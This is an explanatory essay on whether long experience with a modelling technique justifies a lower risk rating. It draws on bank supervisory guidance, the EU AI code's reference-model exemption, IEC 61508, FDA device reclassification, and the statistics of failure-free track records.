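# Should familiarity with an AI technique lower its assessed risk rating?

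## What a risk rating measures and what familiarity can mean

Banks, insurers and many other organisations use models to help make decisions, from short statistical formulas to large AI systems. Because a faulty or misused model can do damage, an organisation will often give each one a risk rating, usually one of three or four categories such as low, medium and high. The rating determines how often independent reviewers examine the model, how senior an approval it needs and how closely staff monitor its results. As people gain experience with a kind of model, they begin to ask whether it still needs so much attention.

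Suppose a mid-sized bank has used the same type of credit model for eight years to estimate how likely consumer loan applicants are to default. The model uses gradient boosting, a machine-learning technique that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Nothing has gone seriously wrong. The bank rates the model high-risk, so a separate team validates it every year, checking that it is sound and fit for its use. The model's owner, the manager responsible for it, now asks for a medium rating and a validation every three years. The owner argues that the technique is old, every competitor uses it, it has worked at the bank for eight years, and the team knows it thoroughly.

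### How a bank builds a rating

Most rating schemes resemble a credit assessment. A lender grading a borrower considers the probability of default and the loss if default happens. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, in *Model risk tiering*, describe the same two dimensions in the way financial firms rate models: the likelihood that a model fails, and the impact if it does. In the simplest version the two multiply:

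expected loss per year = chance of a serious failure in a year × loss if it happens

Suppose the credit model covered $200 million of loans at launch, and a serious failure would have cost 5% of that, or $10 million. If reviewers put the chance of such a failure at 4% a year, the expected loss was $10 million × 0.04, or $400,000 a year.

Banks seldom have good enough numbers for this calculation, so they use proxies and judgement. They assign points for impact based on factors such as the money at stake, the number of customers and the model's purpose. They assign points for likelihood based on the model's complexity, its dependence on other models, the number of people using it and whether the firm has prior experience with the product or the modelling process. Inexperience therefore already raises ratings in practice. For example, the sample scorecard that Kiritz and colleagues print adds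 points for "new algorithms" on a 100-point scale, where the middle tier starts at 50 and the top tier at 80.

ProSight, a US association of financial institutions, offers smaller banks a simpler scorecard in its *Model Risk Framework for Medium-Sized and Small Banks* (2025). It scores a model from 0 (low risk) to 5 (high risk) on each of ten lines, including "maturity", and allows a discretionary adjustment. If the lines count equally, going from brand new to fully mature would lower a model's score by at most 5 points out of 50. But ProSight also treats long use in the industry as a sign of lower complexity, and past accuracy presumably counts under the line for outcomes analysis. The same eight years could therefore lower the score on three lines by up to 15 points in total, which is a lot for what may be one piece of evidence.

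Likelihood and impact are both estimates, and their uncertainty matters separately from their values. The 4% at launch was a guess. Reviewers might have been confident that the true figure lay between 3% and 5%, or found anything from 1% to 15% credible. If the average is 4% either way, the expected loss is the same, but a sensible bank would check the model more thoroughly in the second case because there is more to learn. In *Guideline E-23* (2025), Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, accepts "uncertainty and impact" as one way to organise a rating.

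OSFI expects the rating to drive the depth and frequency of review, the documentation, the level of approval and the monitoring. It also expects the rating to set how long the institution waits before reassessing it, so a rating that is too low can stay that way for some time.

The distinction between inherent and residual risk also matters for the owner's request. Inherent risk is the risk a model poses before accounting for controls, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. Sources define inherent risk differently. ProSight uses "inherent" mainly for a model's exposure and its role in decisions, and classes complexity and data quality as "intrinsic" risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the US banking agencies issued jointly in April 2026, does nearly the reverse. It defines inherent risk in terms of assumptions, complexity and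 data, while exposure and purpose together make up "materiality". OSFI's broader usage, which covers both a model's weaknesses and the consequences of using it, fits the contrast with residual risk best.

Most banks rate inherent risk because, as Kiritz and colleagues explain, a model would otherwise swing between tiers from one review to the next. Good controls would lower the rating, the lower rating would loosen the controls, and the looser controls would push the rating back up.

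The credit model's clean record has the same problem. For eight years a separate team validated the model annually, staff watched its error rates, and, in many banks, loan officers looked again at borderline refusals. The record shows how the model behaved with these checks in place, so it is evidence about residual risk. The owner wants to use it to lower the inherent rating, which would then remove some of the checks that may have kept the record clean. The record still has value, but the bank would need to know how many problems the checks caught and how bad those problems would have been otherwise. The owner's case is much better if the eight validations found nothing of consequence than if they found a serious fault every other year and the developers fixed it in time.

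### Four things "familiar" can mean

The owner ran four claims together, and each could be true while the others are false.

An old technique has the advantage that researchers have had time to publish its weaknesses and programmers have had time to find the bugs in the standard software. But none of this knowledge concerns the bank's own data. Gradient boosting is decades old, but the bank retrains its model every year on new applications, and the current version is eleven months old. The bank also added a new data supplier last year. An error in that supplier's income field would be a new fault, despite the technique's age.

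Gradient boosting made up 32% of all AI use cases in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, and was by far the most common model type. AI credit models are also common. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts credit risk modelling at 54%, among the leading uses in risk and compliance. But a competitor's good experience carries over only if the competitor uses the model in a similar way. ProSight describes two banks with the same vendor's credit approval model. One uses it to decide consumer loans automatically, with a credit officer reviewing borderline refusals. At the other, an officer considers the model's output as one of ten equally weighted factors. The second bank could go years without trouble and learn very little about the first bank's risk.

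Popularity can also add risk. The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models share assumptions, data or methods and so may go wrong together. The Bank of England, replying in 2026 to a parliamentary report on AI in finance, named concentration among outside model providers as a risk under study. If every lender in a region uses the same method, they could all misjudge the same borrowers at the same time, and the method's popularity would not reduce the harm.

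A track record of the bank's own is better evidence, since it comes from the bank's own customers and systems. Its value depends on what the record contains. How many loans did the model decide, under what economic conditions, and with which versions? Credit models also have a blind spot here. The bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have. A model that wrongly turned away thousands of good customers could show eight years of excellent results. (How much a record without failures can prove is partly a matter of statistics, and the answer is often less than people expect.)

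Familiarity can mean that the team understands the model. In the strict sense, this means staff can correctly predict when and how the model will fail. For the credit model, they might predict that it will underestimate defaults among self-employed applicants once interest rates pass a certain level, and by roughly how much. Long use doesn't guarantee this kind of knowledge. ProSight warns of a bank that uses its in-house models successfully for several years, until the people who built them leave. When a problem comes up, there is no documentation and nobody can read the code, so the bank has to pay an outsider to reverse-engineer its own model.

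In the Bank of England's survey, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to within three years reported only a partial understanding of the AI they use, and 34% reported a complete one. The main reason for the gap was that firms understood models from outside suppliers less well than those they had built. The percentages are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI, so they don't measure how well firms understand gradient boosting in particular.

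People can also understand a technique that has no track record. A new lender could open with a simple points-based score and have staff who can explain every point and list the situations in which the score will be misleading.

### The case for a lower rating, and the case against

The owner's best argument is that the original rating partly reflected ignorance, some of which has gone. At launch the reviewers had test results but no loan outcomes. A three-year loan takes three years to show whether the borrower repays in full, so at first the bank could not do a proper backtest, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Now it can do one for several generations of loans that have run their full term. Adding points to a scorecard because an algorithm is new also implies removing them once it no longer is.

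Reviewing every model to a high standard can also overload a bank's validators. A large US bank may have several hundred or even thousands of models, and people able to validate them are scarce. Kiritz and colleagues saw an institution with a large validation unit that held every model to one high standard. The unit fell behind, and the late validations held up the business. To reduce the load, the institution tried to drop all non-statistical models from the framework, which led to serious trouble with supervisors over judgement-based models for money-laundering controls and stress tests. As a rule of thumb, Kiritz and colleagues consider a higher tier too broad to direct attention if it contains more than about 30–40% of a firm's models. A bank that only ever moves models upwards will eventually exceed that share. Customers can also lose out if a better version of the credit model waits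 six months for approval while the bank keeps refusing people based on the worse one.

Those who oppose the request argue that experience changes how people feel about a risk faster than it changes the risk. After eight quiet years the committee feels safer, but it would feel just as safe if the model had merely been lucky. Psychologists call this weakening response habituation. Opponents also argue that familiarity can increase the risk by changing what people do. A reviewer may skim the monitoring report because it has been fine every quarter. The sales department may start using the score for bigger loans, or for self-employed applicants, who hardly appear in the data behind the model. The PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, tells firms in its *Model risk management principles for banks* to assume more model risk whenever they use a model beyond the range of data used to estimate it.

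Incentives make this worse. Each validation takes up the owner's staff time and causes delay, so the owner gains from a lower rating, while hardly anyone in the bank has a similar reason to ask for a higher one. Some banks let the head of model risk override the scorecard only upwards, apparently in response to that pressure. A bank that lowered a rating in error would also probably be slow to admit it, because moving the model back up a tier can mean a lot of extra work for its owner, developers and reviewers.

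Both sides can accept that knowledge about a model should affect its rating. They disagree about how much people learn from eight years of use when nobody has set out to collect that knowledge.

### Which parts of a rating experience can change

Experience can change the likelihood of failure in two ways. Staff may find and fix faults, which makes failure less common. Or they may learn that the first estimate was too high or too low. Eight years of frequent small errors, for example, would be a reason to raise the rating. Experience can also narrow the uncertainty about both the likelihood and the cost of failure, at least for conditions the bank has met. Small failures, for instance, give some idea of what a larger one would cost.

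A model's record of few failures does not reduce the loss that a failure could cause. Kiritz and colleagues note that firms struggle to estimate how far a model error could move a result, and that a model's historical impact is easier to calculate but arguably less relevant. The possible loss often grows over time, because people give a model that works more to do. Suppose the credit model now covers $800 million of loans instead of $200 million. A failure that loses 5% of that amount would cost $40 million, up from $10 million. Even if the owner is right that the chance of failure has halved, from 4% to 2% a year, the expected annual loss has doubled, from $400,000 to $800,000. To reduce the $40 million, the bank would have to cap the loans or give its credit officers a larger part in the decision, and it could have done either in the model's first year.

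## How rules for banks, medical devices and AI models treat experience

Whether the bank may grant the owner's request depends partly on its supervisor. Supervisors in the United States, Canada and the UK have written or revised their texts on model risk since 2023, and none of these texts lists familiarity with a technique as a reason for a lower rating. Singapore's proposals come closer, because they count novelty as a source of risk. Outside banking, some rule-makers have set out how a product with a good history can qualify for less testing. An EU code does this for large AI models, and an engineering standard does it for the parts of safety systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved a group of medical imaging software into a category with lighter regulation.

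### What bank supervisors put into a rating

The US agencies' joint text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which bankers call SR 26-2. It lists assumptions, complexity, input quality and data constraints as examples of what drives inherent risk, so a bank could add others.

Eight years of use do not make a gradient boosting model with 600 trees any less complex, but they can ease data constraints. The loan outcomes the bank has collected since launch improve the data if they cover the kinds of borrower and economic conditions the model will be applied to. The new data supplier counts against a lower rating. Under the US text, the owner can argue for a lower rating based on the data, but not on the age of gradient boosting.

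The agencies then consider inherent risk together with materiality, and suggest portfolio size as one measure of materiality. The credit model's portfolio has quadrupled, so a committee following the guidance closely would find that inherent risk has probably fallen but materiality has clearly increased.

The US text is more helpful on the owner's second wish, a validation every three years. The agencies set no fixed interval and let the timing depend on the model's purpose and method, data limitations, and how often and how much the bank changes the model. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also notes that it had told community banks they need not validate models every year. A bank could therefore keep a high risk rating and still validate less often, provided it left the model unchanged between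 validations, but this bank retrains its model annually.

US banks have considerable freedom in how they apply the guidance. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Novelty fades by itself, even if the technology keeps changing rapidly. A bank may have used large language models for five years and still be running a version that is three months old. The agencies leave each bank to work out suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits, so the exclusion doesn't amount to a high risk rating. If generative AI came to seem ordinary, the agencies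 would probably bring it into the guidance, where it would get more formal treatment than it does now. In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, distinguished "new" models in its 2023 draft of Guideline E-23, but dropped the distinction from the final text after firms asked what counted as new. Firms also asked how its expectations for generative AI would differ from those for traditional models. OSFI replied that it had added some special considerations for AI but that its principles do not vary with the algorithm. The guideline takes effect in May 2027.

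Novelty still matters in Canada, but for staffing and the content of reviews. OSFI expects institutions to employ people with the right skills for novel technologies, and it lists novel methods among the things a reviewer may examine. This seems sensible, because a team that has never validated a language model needs help with its first one, whether the model drafts marketing emails or approves mortgages.

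The owner's eight years of good results are evidence about residual risk, which OSFI does not expect to drive the main oversight of a model, so they are hard to use directly. OSFI wants institutions to review ratings regularly and update them after trigger events. Its examples of triggers are a fall in performance and a material change in a model's use, data or infrastructure, but not a long run of good results. A bank may still lower a rating at a regular review, but it would have to point to something like more reliable inputs or a smaller role for the model. OSFI also lists portfolio growth as a rating factor, which again supports a higher rating for the credit model.

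OSFI is also wary of relying on another organization's experience with a model. It requires institutions to rate externally developed models on a standalone basis, and explains that a parent company's rating may not reflect the risk to a subsidiary.

In the UK, heavier use of a model can raise its risk rating. In supervisory statement SS1/23, the PRA asks banks to rate each model on materiality and complexity, and it counts how often and how extensively a bank uses the model as a factor in complexity. A UK reviewer could therefore treat daily use of the credit model as a reason for more caution, even though eight years of such use reassures the model's owner.

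The PRA mentions novelty indirectly. It says a bank may, where necessary, extend its complexity assessment to cover unstructured data, possible bias, and how easily people can interpret and explain the model, particularly with "newly advanced approaches or technologies". These factors would still be relevant once a technique is no longer new, because use alone does not make a model explainable.

During the consultation, seven firms complained that the PRA listed too many factors, which would make ratings hard to understand. The PRA responded in its policy statement *PS6/23* (2023) by letting banks choose the relevant factors, but it kept complexity as a required part of the rating, reasoning that more complex models are prone to greater uncertainty. The changes marked up in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) do not change the rating principle.

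Much of the rest of SS1/23 concerns what a bank has found out about its model. The PRA wants the rating to reflect the extra uncertainty when the development data don't represent the bank's customers. It also wants banks to consider how far developers have compared the model with "challenger" models, which are alternatives built for the same job. A bank can improve on both points by doing more work on the data and comparisons, however long it has used the model. Experience can also count against a model. If staff keep making the same manual correction to its output, the PRA asks the bank to consider whether the design is flawed.

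Models already get a lighter review after first use, without any change to their rating. The PRA says that periodic revalidation is typically less detailed than the original validation, because reviewers mainly check whether the earlier findings still hold. This lighter review depends on the model staying recognisably the same, and PRA officials warned that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Eight annual retrainings of a credit model could produce such a change.

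### Singapore and the mention of novelty

Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and cover all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, which the US agencies left out. Tan adds that the authority plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over a model's life cycle apply from October 2028.

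In November 2025, the authority consulted on proposals that included a rating scheme with three dimensions, which Chambers' *Fintech 2026* summarises as impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is what could happen if the AI fails or someone misuses it. Complexity can arise from "technology, novelty or data". Reliance depends on how much people take part in or oversee the process the AI supports.

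Of the four banking texts, this draft best supports the owner's case for a lower rating. If novelty adds to complexity, a technique should count as less complex once it is no longer new. The draft wording is unclear, though, about what has to be new. Gradient boosting is well established, but the bank's current version and one of its data suppliers are recent.

Growing reliance on a model may also cancel some of the gain from familiarity. Suppose loan officers checked every refusal in the model's first year but now check one in twenty because it has been right so often. The model is less novel, but the bank relies on it more. Under a three-dimensional scheme, the committee would have to record both changes, and the increase in reliance could easily be the larger. A scorecard that rates maturity but not reliance would record only the improvement.

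### The EU test for "similarly safe or safer" models

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can sign the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet those duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers what the Act calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model.

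Signatories normally have to bring in qualified independent evaluators to test a model for each of these risks, in addition to testing it themselves. Under Appendix 2 of the chapter, they may skip the independent evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for the exemption on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

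The developer first needs a reference. An older model can serve as one if it meets three conditions:

1. The older model was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or else it has gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The developer can see enough of how the older model works, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted when the developer built the model itself.
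3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

Whether a model meets the first condition depends partly on its release date. A model that went on sale in June 2025 can meet it without any assessment under the Code, but one released in August 2025 must go through the whole process. An early date doesn't guarantee much experience, since a model released a week before the Code's publication meets the condition as well as one with two years of heavy use. The date rule is mainly a transitional arrangement, because without it developers would have had no reference models when the Code began.

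The second condition assumes that a developer is familiar with its own model. A developer probably knows more about its own model than about a competitor's, but that does not mean it can predict how the model will fail. Developers of large language models regularly discover abilities and faults in their own models after release.

The new model must then pass three tests against the reference. Suppose a developer has model A from June 2025 and wants to release model B, which is smaller and cheaper. The risk being assessed is help with biological weapons.

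The developer first asks how B could contribute to such a weapon, and must not foresee any scenario that differs materially from those for A. It then runs both models on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to carry out. These benchmarks measure dangerous ability, so B must score no higher than A on any of them, apart from a negligible margin. For the third test, the developer must know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that could be expected to increase the risk. If B could place orders with a DNA synthesis company and A could not, B would fail this test even with lower benchmark scores. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of A.

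These tests are stricter than the owner's argument in the credit case. They compare two particular versions, so "another gradient boosting model" would not be enough. They also limit which models can rely on a reference from before July 2025. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are far more capable than anything on sale in mid-2025, so they would exceed the old scores and need a newer reference or an independent evaluation. The exemption is therefore most useful for smaller models and modest updates.

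If nobody outside the company ever tested model A thoroughly, showing that B is no worse than A gives little evidence of how dangerous either of them is. The benchmarks fill only part of this gap, since a quick test measures what a model knows more easily than how it behaves over a long task. Some developers' own risk reports rely on similar comparisons with earlier models and have the same problem. Small permitted differences might also accumulate if developers could compare C with B after comparing B with A, much as the PRA fears with repeated recalibration.

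The Code covers the case where a reference model turns out to be unsafe. Suppose researchers show that model A gives dangerous help after all, and A loses its status as a safe reference model. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference model that B can match, or to put B through everything it had skipped. Experience can therefore be grounds for ending the exemption as well as for granting it. But six months is a long time for a model with millions of users, and the developer can keep B on the market throughout unless some other duty requires it to act.

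### Components "proven in use"

Engineers have dealt with the same problem for decades, usually with simpler technology. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and processes, such as one that closes a valve when tank pressure gets too high. An analysis of the hazard determines how reliable the protection must be, on a scale of four safety integrity levels.

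Parts can fail because they wear out or because of a mistake in their design. Design mistakes are hard to quantify, since the part fails every time the triggering conditions occur and never otherwise. A manufacturer normally deals with them by showing that it followed demanding methods of specification, design and testing. The standard also allows an engineer to argue that a part is "proven in use", meaning that its history shows dangerous design faults to be unlikely enough for the required level.

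The conditions are narrow. The part must have a restricted and clearly specified function. The history must belong to a specific configuration, so a sensor's record doesn't automatically carry over when its firmware changes. Past conditions of use must be the same as future ones or sufficiently close, and the engineer must analyse any differences. Only periods in which users effectively detected and reported all failures count towards the record.

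The last condition excludes much ordinary experience. For example, three complaints about 2,000 pressure sensors sold are very weak evidence that the sensors are reliable if customers usually throw a broken one away and buy another. A protective sensor may also go years without being exposed to high pressure, so a fault that appears only at high pressure would stay hidden.

The credit model would have trouble meeting nearly all of these conditions. Its configuration changes every year. The portfolio has quadrupled, so its present borrowers may differ from the earlier ones. The bank also cannot observe one type of failure, refusing customers who would have repaid. Large language models would have trouble meeting even the first condition, because people value them for not having a restricted function. IEC 61508 was not written for either kind of model, so this comparison is not a compliance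 test, but a bank could ask the same questions.

The standard also distinguishes the required safety integrity level from the evidence that a part meets it, while the owner's request conflates them. The hazard still determines the level, so a good service history does not lower it, but it does change what evidence an engineer may use to show that the part meets it. A bank following the same approach would keep the credit model's rating at high and let eight years of well-documented outcomes replace some of the tests in the next validation.

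### Software that reads mammograms

The FDA went further than IEC 61508 and changed the risk category itself. It sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The manufacturer of a class III device usually needs premarket approval, which requires evidence that the particular device is safe and effective. For most class II devices, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale and meets any "special controls" the FDA has set for that type.

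Computer-aided detection software marks places on a medical image that a radiologist may want to look at again. The FDA approved the first such product for mammograms in 1998, as a class III device. The FDA's *Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* moved the software to class II in January 2020, along with similar products for breast ultrasound, lung nodules and tooth decay.

US law lets the FDA reclassify a device based on new information. To put a device in class II, the FDA must know enough to write controls that give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Time on the market is not the legal test, but more than twenty years of applications and use helped show what could go wrong, such as missed lesions and false alarms, and how a manufacturer could test for it. The special controls require manufacturers to show that radiologists perform better with the software than without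 it.

By 2020 there was already good reason to ask whether they did so in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 US mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection software and about 130,000 that they read without it. The images dated from 2003 to 2009, when the software was already widely used.

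Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of women without cancer when they used it and 91.4% when they didn't. With or without it, they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Lehman and colleagues also found that, among 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software, the odds of detecting a cancer that was present were about half as high when they used it.

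The study was not a randomised trial, so clinics that bought the software may have differed from those that did not, and statistical adjustment can't remove every such difference. The result for the 107 radiologists also has a wide margin of error. Even so, a substantial benefit from the software should have left some sign in data from more than 600,000 examinations.

The reclassification is still defensible. Software that adds no benefit is not necessarily dangerous, and the FDA had to decide only whether lighter controls could manage the risk. The special controls also require manufacturers to show that the software improves radiologists' readings, which the record had not shown. But manufacturers usually show this in reader studies, where radiologists read a prepared set of images containing far more cancers than ordinary screening does. The older products had also tested well enough to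 win approval, yet Lehman and colleagues found no benefit in the clinics they studied.

Newer software has done better. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software first scored each mammogram for risk, and a single radiologist read most of those with lower scores. Radiologists in the AI group detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% in the standard group, with no more false alarms.

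Finding more cancers at screening is no benefit if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which indicates how many dangerous tumours the screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure. Interim results had already shown that it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

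In 2015, a hospital manager could have said correctly that mammography software was familiar and had caused no trouble, but that would not have shown whether it worked. The good results of 2026 come from a different technique that does a similar job, so neither the old results nor the new ones are evidence about the other technique. The Swedish researchers also directly tested the effect of relaxing a control. They removed the second radiologist from most examinations in one group, kept two radiologists in the other, and counted the cancers missed in each group.

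### Time, similarity and performance as proof

The rules differ in how much experience can achieve and in the proof they ask for.

| Rule | What experience can change | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | The rating, if data or inputs improve; the timing of validation | Evidence about the model's data, changes and use |
| OSFI, E-23 | The rating, at a regular review or after a trigger event | Evidence about inherent risk |
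| PRA, SS1/23 | The depth of later validations; parts of the rating | Earlier findings that still hold, representative data, comparison with other models |
| Singapore's 2025 proposals | The novelty part of complexity | Not specified in the three dimensions |
| EU Code, Appendix 2 | The need for independent evaluation of one risk | Similarity to a reference model, which may qualify partly by date |
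| IEC 61508, proven in use | The evidence needed to meet a fixed safety level | Similar use and a complete record of failures |
| FDA reclassification | The class of the device | Enough knowledge to write controls, then equivalence and better reading |

Elapsed time matters very little in any of these rules, and it appears explicitly only in the EU Code, as a calendar date. Similarity matters much more, both in the EU's comparison with a reference model and in the FDA's comparison with a device already on sale. Relying on similarity avoids a lot of repeated testing, but it also carries over any mistake in the original judgement.

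Measured performance is the most demanding kind of proof, and the result depends on where the test takes place, as the mammography software showed. Banks face such a test under the Basel backtesting rule, which requires them to hold more capital if their trading losses exceed the model's forecasts too often.

The EU Code and IEC 61508 differ most in how they treat missing information. Under the EU Code, a developer can use an older AI model as a reference if, among other conditions, there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A model can meet that condition even if nobody has looked for problems. Under IEC 61508, an engineer who wants to call a sensor proven in use has to show that users would have noticed and reported its failures, which is impossible if nobody has looked for them.

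## What a record without failures can prove

Suppose the bank could show that its credit model had never had a serious failure, and that staff would have noticed one. This record would be some evidence that the model is safe, but how much depends mostly on how often the feared failure would happen anyway. The owner would probably treat the record as proof.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a model fails on any one use. Assume that p stays the same and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one use safely is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n uses safely is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

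(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a technique has been used n times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. That bound is 0.3% after 1,000 uses and three in a million after 1,000,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 50 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 6%.

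The 5% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record without failures would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. The true rate may also be far lower than the bound, or zero, but the record can't show that.

The result depends heavily on what the bank counts as one use. For a failure that would affect a whole year's lending at once, the credit model has had eight trials. The approximation is poor for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31% a year. The reviewers guessed 4% at launch, so the record alone cannot rule out a rate nearly eight times as high.

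### What people believed beforehand

To say how likely a failure is, the bank has to combine the record with what it believed before seeing it. It can do this with Bayes' theorem. The bank first gives every possible failure rate a weight, and these weights are called the prior. It then multiplies each weight by the chance that that rate would have produced the record. The result is called the posterior.

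A uniform prior gives every failure rate p from 0 to 100% the same weight. After n uses without a failure, the weights are proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the average failure rate is 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.1% after 1,000 uses and about one in a million after 1,000,000. The 95% upper bound is roughly 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the 3/n given by the rule of three.

The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because it gives even odds that the model fails more than half the time, which nobody believes about a model that has passed its tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior matters. In its example, a long-used contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients.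 The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate.

Winkler and colleagues then use a prior in which the new agent is on average as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its rate is below 0.75%. With this prior, the same 167 patients give an upper bound of 0.11% and an average of 0.022%. The uniform prior would have given an average of 0.59%, about 27 times as high. If there had been many reactions, the data would soon have outweighed the prior. Because there were none, two honest reviewers can use the same record and reach average estimates that differ by a factor of 27, so a committee should ask where the prior came from.

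Choosing the most pessimistic figure is not always cautious, because a high estimate of the false-alarm rate makes a real alarm easier to dismiss. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Estimating the false-alarm rate with the rule of three gave about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while the authors' own average estimate gave about 5%. A bank could likewise dismiss a real alert when a fraud model flags something after a long period without alerts.

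The same arithmetic applies to familiarity with a technique. Suppose the bank has built ten gradient boosting models and all ten turned out sound. With a uniform prior, the expected chance that the eleventh is sound is 11/12, or 92%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this formula to software development methods and think even its result is probably optimistic, because it treats the new product as one more draw from the same population as the old ones, and there is no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Ten sound credit card models might be strong evidence that an eleventh will be sound, but rather weak evidence about a mortgage model.

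### Ten calm years

Suppose two reviewers agree that a model could cause a disaster, but one puts the chance at 1% a year and the other at 0.1%. Ten years then pass without a disaster. The chance of that was 0.99^10, or about 0.904, if the first reviewer is right, and 0.999^10, or about 0.990, if the second is.

Both reviewers expected a calm decade, so getting one barely helps to decide between their views. A committee that started at 50% for each view should now assign 52% to the lower-risk view. If the disaster would cost $40 million, the committee's expected annual loss has fallen from $220,000 to about $212,000. Reaching 95% would take about 325 calm years in total.

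The committee would learn far more from one disaster, because a disaster is ten times as likely in any given year on the first view as on the second. If one struck in the eleventh year, the committee's confidence in the safer view should fall from 52% to about 10%. Nearly all the evidence about rare disasters comes from the disasters themselves, which may be part of the reason people who judge by experience tend to underweight rare events.

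The credit model's owner wants the committee to accept that the chance of a serious failure has fallen from 4% to 2% a year. The chance of going eight years without one is 72% at the 4% rate and 85% at the 2% rate. If the committee considered the two rates equally likely beforehand, its average estimate should drop from 3% to 2.9%. The owner may still be right, but would need other evidence.

### A million uses in one calm period

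The owner can fairly count the model's million decisions as a million trials for faults that affect applications one at a time, such as mishandling an unusual job title. But the serious failure the bank fears would probably come from something many loans share, such as a rise in unemployment or an error in a supplier's data. Borrowers who depend on the same economy tend to default together. If unemployment stayed low for eight years, all million decisions tested the model in much the same conditions.

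Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If uses come in groups of m, and the failures of any two uses in a group have a correlation of ρ, then n uses carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. A million applications over eight years is 125,000 a year. If ρ is zero, they count as a million trials. If ρ is 0.01, they count as only about 800, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from three in a million to almost 0.4%. If ρ is 1, they count as eight, and even that is generous when neighbouring years share an economy.

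A correlation of 0.01 is too small for anyone to notice in daily work, and a clean record cannot reveal it because there are no failures to correlate. The bank has to estimate ρ from other data, such as older recessions or other lenders' losses. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study a related problem, in which one failure makes the next more or less likely. Their method requires assessors to put a number on their confidence that such a dependence exists.

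### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation has the widest gap between what people want a record to prove and what it can prove. Some critical aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the requirement isn't excessive.

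In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this level of reliability. A system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

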